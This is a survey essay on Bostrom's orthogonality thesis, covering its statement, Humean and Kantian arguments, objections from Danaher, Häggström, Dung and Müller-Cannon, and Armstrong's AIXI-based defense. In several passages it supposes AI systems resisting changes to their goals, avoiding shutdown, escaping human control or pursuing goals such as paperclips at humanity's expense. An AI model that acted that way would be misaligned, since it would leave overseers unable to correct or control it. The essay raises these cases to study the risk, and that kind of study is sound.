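# Bostrom's orthogonality thesis: the original statement, its sources and its philosophical defenses

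## What Bostrom claimed in 2012

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A machine far cleverer than any human might care about human welfare, or only about the number of paperclips in existence. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, stated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. He paired it with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with many different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources.

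Bostrom was opposing the belief that high intelligence guarantees good ends. J. Storrs Hall gave a weaker, optimistic version of this belief in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*. Hall observed that criminality falls as IQ rises among humans. He argued that lying and stealing benefit an agent only in the short term, and that smarter agents are more likely to understand this. A machine with no fixed lifespan would have more reason than we do to look far ahead, and it could read all of moral philosophy and understand it better than we do. Hall did not think goodness was automatic. He expected companies and armies to build selfish or aggressive machines, and he warned that an AI without a conscience would be a "superhuman psychopath". Bostrom's thesis does not refute Hall, because it is about which minds are possible, while Hall was predicting how machines will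 probably turn out.

### The terms

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever the ends are. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve a final goal. Someone who saves money for a boat to go sailing wants the money and the boat instrumentally, and perhaps wants the sailing for its own sake.

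Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence roughly as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. His earlier definition, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), required an intellect to vastly outperform the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". It excluded the chess computer Deep Blue, which was good at only one thing, and corporations, which are too loosely integrated to count as intellects. The later wording is safer for his purposes because it omits wisdom. In ordinary speech, a wise person has sound ends as well as effective means, so a definition that required wisdom in that sense would rule out orthogonality before any argument.

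### From human minds to possible minds

Bostrom begins with a space of all possible minds, in which human minds form a small, tight cluster. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem to us to have had vastly different personalities, but only because we judge difference by comparing people with one another. Their brains had the same layered cortex, with the same types of neuron and the same neurotransmitters. Bostrom grants in a footnote that differences which look small can greatly affect how a brain functions, so the shared anatomy proves little about how similar their minds were. Even so, anyone who generalizes from humans to all minds is relying on a sample from one small part of the space.

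People project human motives onto other things. Bostrom borrows an illustration from a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The covers of pulp science fiction magazines sometimes showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist had apparently treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without asking whether a giant insect would be attracted to her. Bostrom adds that an AI could be stranger than the monster. An alien would at least have evolved, so one might expect it to care about food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

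The next step concerns planning. A search for effective plans can serve any goal, in the way that a route planner works for any destination. One can put this in the notation of decision theory, where an ideal agent picks the action *a* that maximises

Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*; P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) measures how much the agent wants that outcome. Better prediction improves the estimates of P and better search finds good actions sooner, but neither changes U. Bostrom's argument depends mostly on this observation, because the comparison of minds removes a reason to expect human-like motives in a machine but gives no reason to think that every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible.

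### The thesis and its caveats

Bostrom wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". He then restated the claim with two hedges. "More or less" allows for exceptions, and "in principle" limits the claim to what could exist, regardless of how hard it would be to build.

The thesis can be pictured as a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point represents an agent with that much intelligence and that goal. Bostrom's use of "orthogonal" is closer to its meaning in statistics and computer science, where orthogonal properties can vary independently, than to its meaning in geometry, "at right angles". John Danaher (2012), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, a commentary on his philosophy blog, noted that the geometric meaning would make for an uninteresting thesis.

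The graph is misleading in one respect, because it suggests that final goals have an order. Intelligence can be ranked at least roughly from less to more, but goals such as counting sand and curing malaria cannot, so they could be rearranged along their axis without changing the claim. Distances and slopes on the graph therefore mean nothing. A table with a row for each level of intelligence and a column for each goal is a better picture. Bostrom's claim is that nearly every cell in this table contains a possible agent. The claim is not about how many real machines will ever occupy each cell, and they could be spread very unevenly.

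Some cells are empty even so, and Bostrom lists three "weak constraints" that account for them:

- **Memory.** Complex goals take up storage. A device as simple as a thermostat could not have the goal of sharing out a city's hospital beds fairly, because it has no room to represent patients, beds or fairness.
- **Integration.** An agent has a goal only if the goal connects with the processes that make its decisions. Suppose a programmer saves the sentence "protect the coral reefs" on a chess computer, in a file that the chess program never opens. The computer does not thereby have the goal of protecting reefs. Connecting the two would take processing power and perhaps some intelligence.
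- **Stability.** A mind that can modify itself may not stay where it starts. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid could rewrite its own code and soon get its wish. The combination is possible for a moment and then disappears.

Later in the paper, Bostrom describes cases in which an agent's goal changes. For instance, an agent might delete a part of its goal that takes a lot of resources to store and rarely affects its choices.

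Danaher thought the memory constraint was the most important of these. It excludes combinations only at the low end of intelligence, so it doesn't weaken an argument about superintelligence. But he asked whether, if low intelligence is incompatible with some goals, high intelligence might be incompatible with others. Bostrom's constraints don't settle this, and neither do the explicit restrictions that Stuart Armstrong wrote into the thesis itself in his longer 2013 defense. Some philosophers think that reason rules out certain goals, and Bostrom replies to them separately.

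### Why intelligence and not rationality

Bostrom's example comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares equally about all of his future, except that he doesn't care about pain or pleasure on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as anyone would. On other days, he prefers agony next Tuesday to the mildest pain at any other time. Parfit held that this preference is irrational, even if the man is not wrong about any fact.

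Bostrom takes no side on that. He uses the word "intelligence" rather than "rationality" because some philosophers define rationality to include standards for good ends, and the hedonist could fail those standards while predicting and planning faultlessly. Bostrom adds that a machine's skill at reaching its ends is what matters for predicting its behavior. A system could be very powerful even if no philosopher would approve of its ends.

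Danaher called this reply "a dubious definitional game". In his view Parfit's example works, if it works at all, because someone with great skill at planning could not sustain such indifference. He has a point about this particular man. If the hedonist arranges a painful Tuesday on Monday, he will try to get out of it on Tuesday, and a good planner would foresee the conflict. But he could pay a nonrefundable deposit to make himself keep the appointment, in which case his planning skill might serve the odd preference instead of removing it. The conflict also arises only because his preferences change with the day of the week, whereas a machine whose goal is to count sand has the same goal every day. Danaher's objection therefore doesn't apply to goals that are merely pointless or cruel. At most, it adds an exception for goals that undermine themselves over time, which the "more or less" in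 Bostrom's thesis can accommodate.

### Does the argument support the thesis or restate it?

Danaher also set out the basic argument in steps:

1. If two parameters are orthogonal, one can vary without any necessary variation in the other.
2. Intelligence and ultimate goals are orthogonal parameters.
3. Therefore any level of intelligence can coexist with any type of final goal.

Step 1 only defines a word. With that definition substituted in, step 2 already amounts to the conclusion, so the argument in this form gives no independent support. Danaher remarked that Bostrom offers no formal defense of step 2. Bostrom instead answers objections, presumably hoping that the thesis will seem more plausible if it survives them. One objection is that intelligent agents would acquire beliefs that motivate them. Bostrom suggests in reply that someone might build a highly intelligent system that has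 nothing like human beliefs or desires and pursues whatever final goal one likes. This answer seems circular because, as Danaher noted, it restates the orthogonality thesis.

The reconstruction is a little unfair, however, because it omits the observation about planning. On Bostrom's definition of intelligence, it is nearly true by definition that planning does not supply its own ends. But it is a substantive claim that planning ability could become superhuman without bringing along something else that changes those ends. Danaher thought that skill at means-ends reasoning must include the capacity to form accurate beliefs, and that these might include moral ones. Whether such beliefs could move an agent to act has been disputed since David Hume. Given the planning argument, it is fair to ask critics what about very good planning would change a goal.

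Danaher suggested that nihilism could also support the thesis. If nihilism is true, and its truth becomes more apparent as intelligence increases, a highly intelligent agent would find that reason neither requires nor forbids any goal. Danaher did not endorse nihilism, and he noted that a thorough nihilist could have no ultimate goal. The high-intelligence rows of the table would then be empty, contrary to Bostrom's thesis.

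### Earlier and later versions

Most of the ideas behind the thesis were in print before 2012. In his 2003 paper, under the heading that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives, Bostrom described a superintelligence whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible and which resists every attempt to change that goal. He also described one that wants only to serve humanity and has no wish to rebel. By then he also distinguished moral insight from moral motivation. To the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, he wrote, a superintelligence could surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, but it would still be up to its designers to specify its original motivations.

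Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three ways intelligence might make an agent kinder: the agent might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting kind disposition, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all three insufficient or unlikely for a highly intelligent AI unless designers deliberately provide for them. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reported a talk in which Joshua Fox explained why the usefulness of kindness is not enough. It depends on others' power to monitor, punish and reward the agent, and humans may have no such power over a superintelligence. Cannon agreed that engineers should not count on benevolence to emerge, but doubted some of the arguments. He questioned whether a machine that destroys the economy in its pursuit of money would really be superintelligent. It probably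 would not be, but this shows at most that a machine whose final goal is money has reason to keep an economy going.

Fox and Shulman had asked specifically about benevolence. Bostrom's 2012 thesis covers every final goal and every level of intelligence, and is about which agents are possible.

Bostrom's 2014 book changed little. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, quotes its version of the thesis, which drops the words about axes and freely varying agents but keeps both hedges. He found hardly any difference in the arguments and noted that, as far as he could tell, the book never defines "final goal". In 2012 he had thought that Bostrom's warnings about unfriendly machines rested on instrumental convergence and might hold even if the orthogonality thesis were false, but in 2014 he called orthogonality central to the case for existential risk. He still thought the objections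 had some force. He concluded that, given the uncertainty and the stakes, we should proceed "as if" the thesis is true, a recommendation of caution that adds no evidence for the thesis.

### How people judge intelligent machines

Psychologists have since measured the belief that Bostrom opposed. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional AI called OmegaAI or, in some studies, a man called Tom, then rated the character's traits.

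Two of the studies defined intelligence much as Bostrom does, as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent is pursuing. They also separated moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and predicting harm, from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and to be fair. In one study, each of 353 people read about an agent of either low or high intelligence. In the other, 362 people rated an agent before and after a breakthrough that made it far more intelligent. The average ratings of the AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, were as follows.

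| Rating of the AI | Low → high intelligence (separate groups) | Before → after the breakthrough (same people) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.08 → 4.01 | 2.22 → 4.73 |
| Moral motivation | 2.77 → 4.03 | 2.76 → 4.51 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.51 → 4.48 | 2.48 → 4.52 |
| Danger | 4.60 → 4.49 | 4.68 → 4.31 |

A rise in competence is reasonable, since knowing what people consider wrong partly depends on intelligence. The rise in motivation is more interesting, and after the breakthrough it was larger for the AI than for Tom, whose score rose from 3.94 to 4.78. In a last study, 365 people answered a direct question about what the breakthrough would change. They expected the AI to become more morally motivated, and both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

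Participants in the two studies rated the highly intelligent AI's moral motivation as only about equal to an average person's or slightly higher. Part of the increase may be justified, because both studies began with a machine of very low intelligence, and under Bostrom's memory constraint such a machine could not have a motive as complex as fairness. In a pilot study that asked only about morality in general, Myers and Everett instead began with an AI comparable to ChatGPT and made it superintelligent. The rating rose only from 3.22 to 3.46, and trust fell slightly.

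The participants may not disagree with Bostrom either. They said what they expected of an intelligent machine, and someone can expect companies to build well-behaved machines while accepting that a malevolent one is possible. Myers and Everett acknowledge that the more capable AI systems now in use tend to match human moral judgments better, and they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. They worry that people credit intelligence instead, and would trust a capable model released without that training just as much.

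## Hume, moral knowledge and motivation

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason finds facts, while desires move people to act. Writers on AI borrow three ideas from his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), and these support the orthogonality thesis in different ways.

### Three ideas from the *Treatise*

Bostrom uses the idea that beliefs alone do not motivate. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, wrote that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". He recognised two kinds of reasoning and argued that neither moves anyone by itself. A merchant does arithmetic on his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. Reasoning about causes and effects also depends on desire, since learning that one thing causes another does not change what we do if we are indifferent to both. Philosophers now call this view the Humean theory of motivation, which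 holds that action requires a desire as well as a belief.

Later in the same section, Hume argued that no desire is contrary to reason. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but a desire, like thirst, represents nothing and so cannot be false. He concluded that a man who would let the whole world be destroyed to avoid a scratch on his finger is not going against reason. Hume accepted that a desire can rest on a mistake, as when someone wants a fruit that he wrongly expects to taste good, and that the desire goes away when he learns the truth. But he thought that the belief was unreasonable, not the desire. His claim that desires cannot be contrary to reason is independent of his claim about motivation, since a critic could agree that no argument would move the man in Hume's example and still call him irrational.

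The third idea is about "is" and "ought". In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume complained that moral writers move from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Scholars dispute what he meant, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*. On one reading, no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises.

Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, needs only the weaker claim that we can separate questions of fact from questions about what is better, and answer the factual ones on their own. "How many paperclips would this plan produce?" and "Which plan would produce a lot of paperclips?" are both factual questions. A machine that answers both well and acts on the answers can make paperclips very effectively. In Yudkowsky's view, such a machine does not disagree with us about the value of human life, because it never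 considers the matter. Its existence would therefore not show that all moralities are equally justified. The gap between "is" and "ought" has little to do with motives, however, since someone could find a valid proof of an "ought" and remain unmoved by it.

### Hume and Kant

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, attributes to Hume the view that a system could have any degree of intelligence and rationality and still have arbitrary values. This is close to the claim that no desire is contrary to reason. The view goes further than Bostrom's thesis, which leaves out rationality. Chalmers contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's view that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if rationality increases with intelligence, then machines that design ever more intelligent machines might set off a "morality explosion" as well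 as an intelligence explosion.

Chalmers lists several ways in which this hope could fail. Intelligence and rationality may be separable, and Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality. Even if intelligence does constrain values, it might favour values other than moral ones. Chalmers leans towards Hume without being certain. He says that designs which separate goals from reasoning are certainly possible, "at least in limited systems", but he doubts that all AIs will be designed this way or that doing so is an effective route to AI. The dispute is about the most intelligent systems, and a limited system that keeps its goals separate is weak evidence about those.

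A Kantian future might also be bad for humans. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press) raises the possibility that rational machines would converge on some cosmic purpose to which humans are irrelevant. Machines designed to be friendly might then disregard us.

### The objection that Hume's theory blocks

Bostrom brings in Hume to answer one objection:

1. A sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong.
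2. Those beliefs would necessarily produce certain motives, such as a motive to avoid cruelty.
3. Therefore a sufficiently intelligent agent would have those motives.

On the Humean theory, step 2 is false. Hume was arguing against philosophers who thought moral truths bind every rational being, including God. He replied that it is "one thing to know virtue, and another to conform the will to it". His opponents would have to prove that moral knowledge influences every well-disposed mind, however much those minds differ in other ways. He thought nobody could prove this without experience of those minds.

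Hume's moral theory also offers a reason to reject step 1. He believed that moral judgments influence action and that reason alone cannot, so he concluded that moral judgments depend partly on feeling. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his position, a rational being without feelings could not tell virtue from vice. On this view, a brilliant machine without feelings would never believe that cruelty is wrong, at least not in the sense that people do.

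### If Hume is wrong

Suppose instead that some beliefs do motivate on their own. Bostrom describes three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could still be true:

- The agent could have other desires that are strong enough to override the motives its beliefs produce.
- High intelligence might not guarantee that an agent acquires the self-motivating beliefs.
- Someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to beliefs or desires, and still make it pursue any given goal.

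The appeal to overriding desires is plausible because people often act against their moral beliefs. Someone who thinks lying is wrong may feel some pull towards honesty and still lie to keep a job. A machine could likewise feel some moral pull and keep counting sand. The moral pull would decide between two plans that were equally good for counting, so counting would not be the machine's only motive, but "more or less any final goal" allows for that. A Kantian could reply that full moral understanding outweighs every other desire. Bostrom's suggestion does not rebut this reply, because it assumes that motives arising from beliefs have limited strength.

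The suggestion about missing beliefs is harder to assess, because a superintelligence would presumably outperform humans in ethics too. Bostrom replies that an agent might plan perfectly and yet lack some faculty it would need to comprehend moral facts fully. The thesis could then be true even if such facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them. *the domain of orthogonality*, an online essay, rejects this and argues that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of goals and intelligence. The disagreement depends on whether moral understanding is more like color vision or arithmetic. A planner could do without something like color vision, just as a color-blind physicist can master optics, but a very good planner could hardly lack something like arithmetic, which planners need for almost everything.

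The alien system is the weakest of the three suggestions because it is hard to picture. A machine that tracks how many paperclips exist and acts to increase that number already has something that works like a belief and something that works like a desire.

### Does Hume's theory establish the thesis?

Hume's theory, even if true, would not establish the orthogonality thesis. It implies that beliefs and desires are distinct and that action requires both, but it does not follow that every desire can accompany every level of intelligence. Height and weight, for example, are also distinct, but nobody is two metres tall and weighs one kilogram.

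Intelligence may require certain desires. A child with no curiosity would learn little, and perhaps no mind becomes brilliant unless it wants to understand things for their own sake. Yudkowsky answers that a paperclip maximizer would study electromagnetism because the knowledge would help it make paperclips. His answer works for a machine that already understands what knowledge is good for, but less well for one just starting to learn. Even if a machine did need curiosity as a final goal, it could still have making paperclips as another final goal.

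Intelligence might also produce desires. Hume accepted that reason can excite a passion by revealing something that a person is apt to care about. For example, a tourist who learns how medieval masons built a cathedral may come to love cathedrals. Hume could say that the tourist's existing dispositions partly caused this love, and that a different mind might learn the same facts and feel nothing. But he also held that we discover causes only by experience, so by his own standard nobody can rule out in advance that great intelligence causes benevolence.

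The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that the burden of proof is on critics of the thesis. To undermine it, they must show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. This is a reasonable demand of anyone who claims the thesis is false, but someone who only doubts it can point out that Hume's theory leaves the question open.

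### The argument from moral realism

Dung also examines an objection from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who raised it in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). Dung cites the paper as 2018. The argument has three premises:

1. There are objective moral facts (moral realism).
2. These facts are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has a motive to do it (moral internalism).
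4. Therefore a superintelligence would necessarily have a motive to act morally.

Häggström called his criticisms of Bostrom's framework "far from conclusive", but the premises are not eccentric. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Dung gives the results for metaethicists, the specialists who study the nature of morality:

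| Question | Accept or lean towards | Accept or lean towards | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there objective moral facts? | Realism: 65.35% | Anti-realism: 25.88% | 11.40% |
| Do moral judgments necessarily motivate? | Internalism: 41.18% | Externalism: 44.80% | 16.74% |

Philosophers in general were also divided on motivation. Of the 1,429 who answered that question, 41.01% favoured internalism and 39.33% externalism, according to PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*. The survey had no question on moral skepticism, which Dung describes as a minor position in current debates.

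The argument requires both realism and internalism, and these figures do not show how many metaethicists accept both. If the same people answered both questions, the share could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. Dung expects externalism to be more common among realists than among others, which would reduce the overlap. Many internalists also hold a weaker view than premise 3. They think moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other desires can override the moral motive. A superintelligence might not be normal or rational in the required way, or might have a stronger desire to make paperclips.

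### The amoralist

Dung nevertheless grants the strong version of internalism and argues that the conclusion still gives no protection. He uses a standard figure in ethics, the amoralist, who understands moral theory very well but does not care about it. An amoralist might write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice, yet feel no motive to follow it. Dung suggests that psychopaths may be real examples.

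Strong internalists usually accept that amoralists exist. They deny only that an amoralist who says "I ought to keep my promise" is making a genuine moral judgment. He may be using "ought" merely to report what other people call obligatory, or he may lack the concept. Dung concludes that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment, not a prediction about what intelligent agents will do. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist would have to conclude that it had not made a sincere moral judgment, which Dung calls "not comforting."

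An internalist could answer that Dung has given up premise 2, because a machine that makes no genuine moral judgments does not know the moral facts. It would then be ignorant of a subject that humans know something about, and perhaps should not count as superintelligent. Dung says that the amoralist's failure is independent of intelligence, but an internalist who regards grasping moral concepts as an intellectual achievement would disagree.

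This answer preserves the argument but makes it less useful. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximizer that predicts with extreme accuracy what humans will say and think about goodness, and has no other gap in its ability to predict events. We can decline to call it superintelligent, but it would be just as powerful. Internalism would be reassuring only if someone could show that lacking moral knowledge makes an agent worse at something else, such as predicting people or making plans.

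### Two senses of "intelligence"

A more direct objection is that a highly intelligent machine would think about its goals and replace the bad ones. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop it as a criticism of the following argument:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
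3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to given ends. Because the premises use the word in two senses, the conclusion does not follow. Müller and Cannon therefore do not dispute Bostrom's thesis under his own definition of intelligence, but criticize how others use the thesis.

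Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. People who worry about AI suppose that such a machine could realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can think so far beyond the game could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child may see that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that a machine could think about everything except whether its goal is worth pursuing.

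They consider the reply that a machine might have moral insight but no moral motivation. They doubt that this is possible and ask whether a superintelligence without motivation would be dangerous at all. But a machine without *moral* motivation could still have other motivations, such as the Go player's desire to win.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that all intelligence is instrumental, since he cannot think of any part of it that would not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could consider any thought that humans can, including "keeping a promise is better than breaking it", but whether it would accept that statement depends on what "better" means. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the statement is false when the promise makes no difference to the game, and an intelligent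 machine would reject it. If "better" means something independent of the machine's goal, such as obeying the Ten Commandments, the machine could accept the statement without caring about it.

Müller and Cannon could object that there is an objective sense of "better" that the machine would have to care about. Häggström concedes that this would defeat most of his reasoning. The objection requires a combination of moral realism, knowable moral facts and a strong internalism, which he names the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is skeptical of this combination but does not claim to have refuted it.

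### Judging a new goal by the old one

Häggström, Dung and Yudkowsky all give the same reason why reflection might leave a final goal unchanged. An agent needs some standard for comparing a new goal with its old one, and the standard it has is the old goal. Yudkowsky's example is a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want anyone murdered and foresees that he would commit murders after taking it.

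In the notation of decision theory, changing a goal is one more action to evaluate. An agent whose goal is U will adopt a different goal V only if

Σ P(*o* | adopt V) × U(*o*) > Σ P(*o* | keep U) × U(*o*).

The agent uses its current goal, U, to evaluate both keeping U and switching to another goal, V. V affects the result only because adopting it would change what the agent does later. A machine that wants paperclips would usually expect fewer of them if it started to care about ecosystems, so it would keep its goal. As Dung puts it, a superintelligence may be able to reconsider its goal without having any motive to change it.

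An agent can sometimes have reason to change its final goals. Bostrom notes that an agent might adopt keeping its word as a final goal, and let others verify this, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. Häggström imagines a more powerful AI that orders a paperclip maximizer to care about ecosystems instead. If the maximizer obeys, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips; if not, it will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds. The maximizer obeys because that leads to more paperclips. In all these cases, whether the new goal is morally better matters only if the agent already wanted to improve.

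The argument applies only to agents that choose their goals by the standard of their existing ones. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paperclip maximizer could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal had really been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do, not to maximize them. He later acknowledged that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a stable final goal is possible, which was part of their dispute.

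### Human changes of goal

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result. Dung replies first that our final goals may be basic drives, such as the drives to eat and breathe, which we do not revise. This preserves the comparison between humans and AI only by leaving out most of what people care about. Someone who gives up a career to look after refugees, for example, is not obviously serving those drives. Dung also replies, more plausibly, that humans and machines differ, and that intelligence and final goals could be independent in AI systems even if they are not in us.

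Häggström attributes human flexibility about goals to confusion. He says we do not know what our final goals are, or even whether we have any, so we try out different ones and let other people influence us. Bostrom likewise suggests that people often let their values drift because they do not know exactly what they are. Confusion explains some changes of goal, but it would be odd to call every moral reformer confused.

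Hume thought we mistake calm desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, for reason because we barely feel them. On his account, when a man reflects and gives up a plan for revenge, a calm desire has overcome a violent one. Reflection can then change what people pursue, even if they were not confused, because they already care about several things. A machine that cared about several things might revise its plans in the same way, but one that cared only about paperclips would have no other desire to prompt a revision.

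The fact that humans change their goals counts against the idea that every intelligent agent protects its final goals. It does not refute the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some possible agent at each level of intelligence keeps the goal in question. To refute the thesis, Müller and Cannon would have to show that general intelligence always makes an agent revise certain goals. They cannot show this from human examples, because many intelligent people keep bad goals all their lives.

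There are also positions between the orthogonality thesis and the view that all superintelligences would converge on one goal. Following a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where such paths could end. The orthogonality thesis allows almost any goal to be an end point, while the Moral Realism Tall Order allows only the goal that objective morality prescribes. There could also be a moderate number of end points, in which case designers could not give a superintelligence just any lasting goal, but could still influence which one it ended up with.

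## Armstrong's 2013 argument, step by step

Bostrom defended the orthogonality thesis mainly by answering objections. A year later, Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued for it directly. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) opens with examples of famous scientists who were all highly intelligent but differed enormously in their ethics. Charles Darwin was humanitarian, Isaac Newton was vindictive, and Shirō Ishii ran Japan's biological warfare program. Armstrong treats these examples as only suggestive. He then argues for the thesis in three steps, first for theoretical agents, then for human-level AI, and finally for superintelligence.

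Armstrong calls an agent intelligent if it can achieve its goals in varied situations, however it works inside. He says that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence". In his account, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, so a machine that ends up making ice cream wherever it starts has ice cream among its goals.

### The restricted thesis

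Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to prove the "Gödel statement" of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. The logician Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a true statement it cannot prove. If the agent reasons like such a system, becoming that more intelligent being would make its goal impossible to achieve. A simpler counterexample is an agent that wants to be much less efficient, like Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid. Armstrong adds that it is hard to see how such an agent became intelligent.

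Armstrong therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. He also excludes goals too complex to use, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or that the agent needs twenty years to check. Bostrom allowed for similar exceptions, but Armstrong makes them part of the thesis. His restricted thesis is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. This includes unachievable goals, since an agent can still pursue them. Mathematicians, for example, have occasionally tried to prove that classical logic is inconsistent.

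Armstrong then asks whether such agents can exist at all, and whether we could build them if we could build AI. He admits that his results do not "prove" the thesis for agents we could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. He defends a weaker claim for those agents, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on the final goals they could have. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses an even weaker version, that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal. If superintelligent machines could have only three final goals, this version would still be true, but Armstrong's would be false because intelligence would severely constrain their goals.

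### Why Armstrong sets moral realism aside

Armstrong's opponents include András Kornai, who builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. Armstrong does not try to refute Gewirth, and he leaves moral realism out of his argument. Philosophers disagree about what moral realism means and whether it is true, and nobody can currently settle the matter by experiment. Armstrong asks instead which motivations we could code into an AI, which he regards as a mainly empirical question. He also hopes that studying machines will show which agents moral arguments could influence. We do not expect a cruise missile's trigger to block detonation on the grounds that people will die, and he asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently.

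Armstrong also had a tactical motive. In the online discussion of the 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence*, he wrote that philosophers would get defensive if he even mentioned moral realism.

Armstrong's argument conflicts with the view that moral facts necessarily motivate every highly intelligent agent. If he shows that such an agent can care only about paperclips, that view is false. Philosophers who are sure of the view will therefore conclude that one of his steps must be wrong.

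### Step 1: theoretical agents

Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner and planner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, and then acts again. It starts out knowing nothing about its environment. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explain how it proceeds:

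1. AIXI treats every environment that a computer program could simulate as a hypothesis, including the way that environment gives out rewards.
2. It gives simpler hypotheses more weight. The starting weight of a hypothesis *ν* is 2<sup>−K(*ν*)</sup>, where K(*ν*) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If one hypothesis needs ten more bits than another, it starts with about a thousandth of the weight.
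3. After each observation, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted badly lose weight.
4. It acts so as to maximize its expected total reward, averaged over all the hypotheses according to their weights.

No computer could run AIXI, because K(*ν*) is uncomputable. Yudkowsky (2015) describes a computable variant, AIXI-tl, which considers only hypotheses up to length *l* that it can compute within time *t*. AIXI-tl would still need a vast amount of computing power.

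Armstrong calls AIXI the "theoretically best agent" among reward maximizers, but as Genewein and colleagues point out, it has the highest expected reward on average, not in every environment. The average also depends on the universal machine (roughly, the programming language) used to measure the length of programs. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), a bad choice of machine makes AIXI misbehave drastically, and an agent that is optimal under one choice can score close to the minimum under another. However, Armstrong needs only a very capable agent that will work for any reward, and nothing in AIXI's procedure depends on what the reward is for.

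Since AIXI could not exist in our world, Armstrong adds a thought experiment. An AIXI-like agent with unlimited resources and some goal G has to design an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve G. It uses its enormous intelligence to find the most effective design. Because the AI it designs could exist in our world, a highly intelligent agent with goal G can exist here even though its designer cannot.

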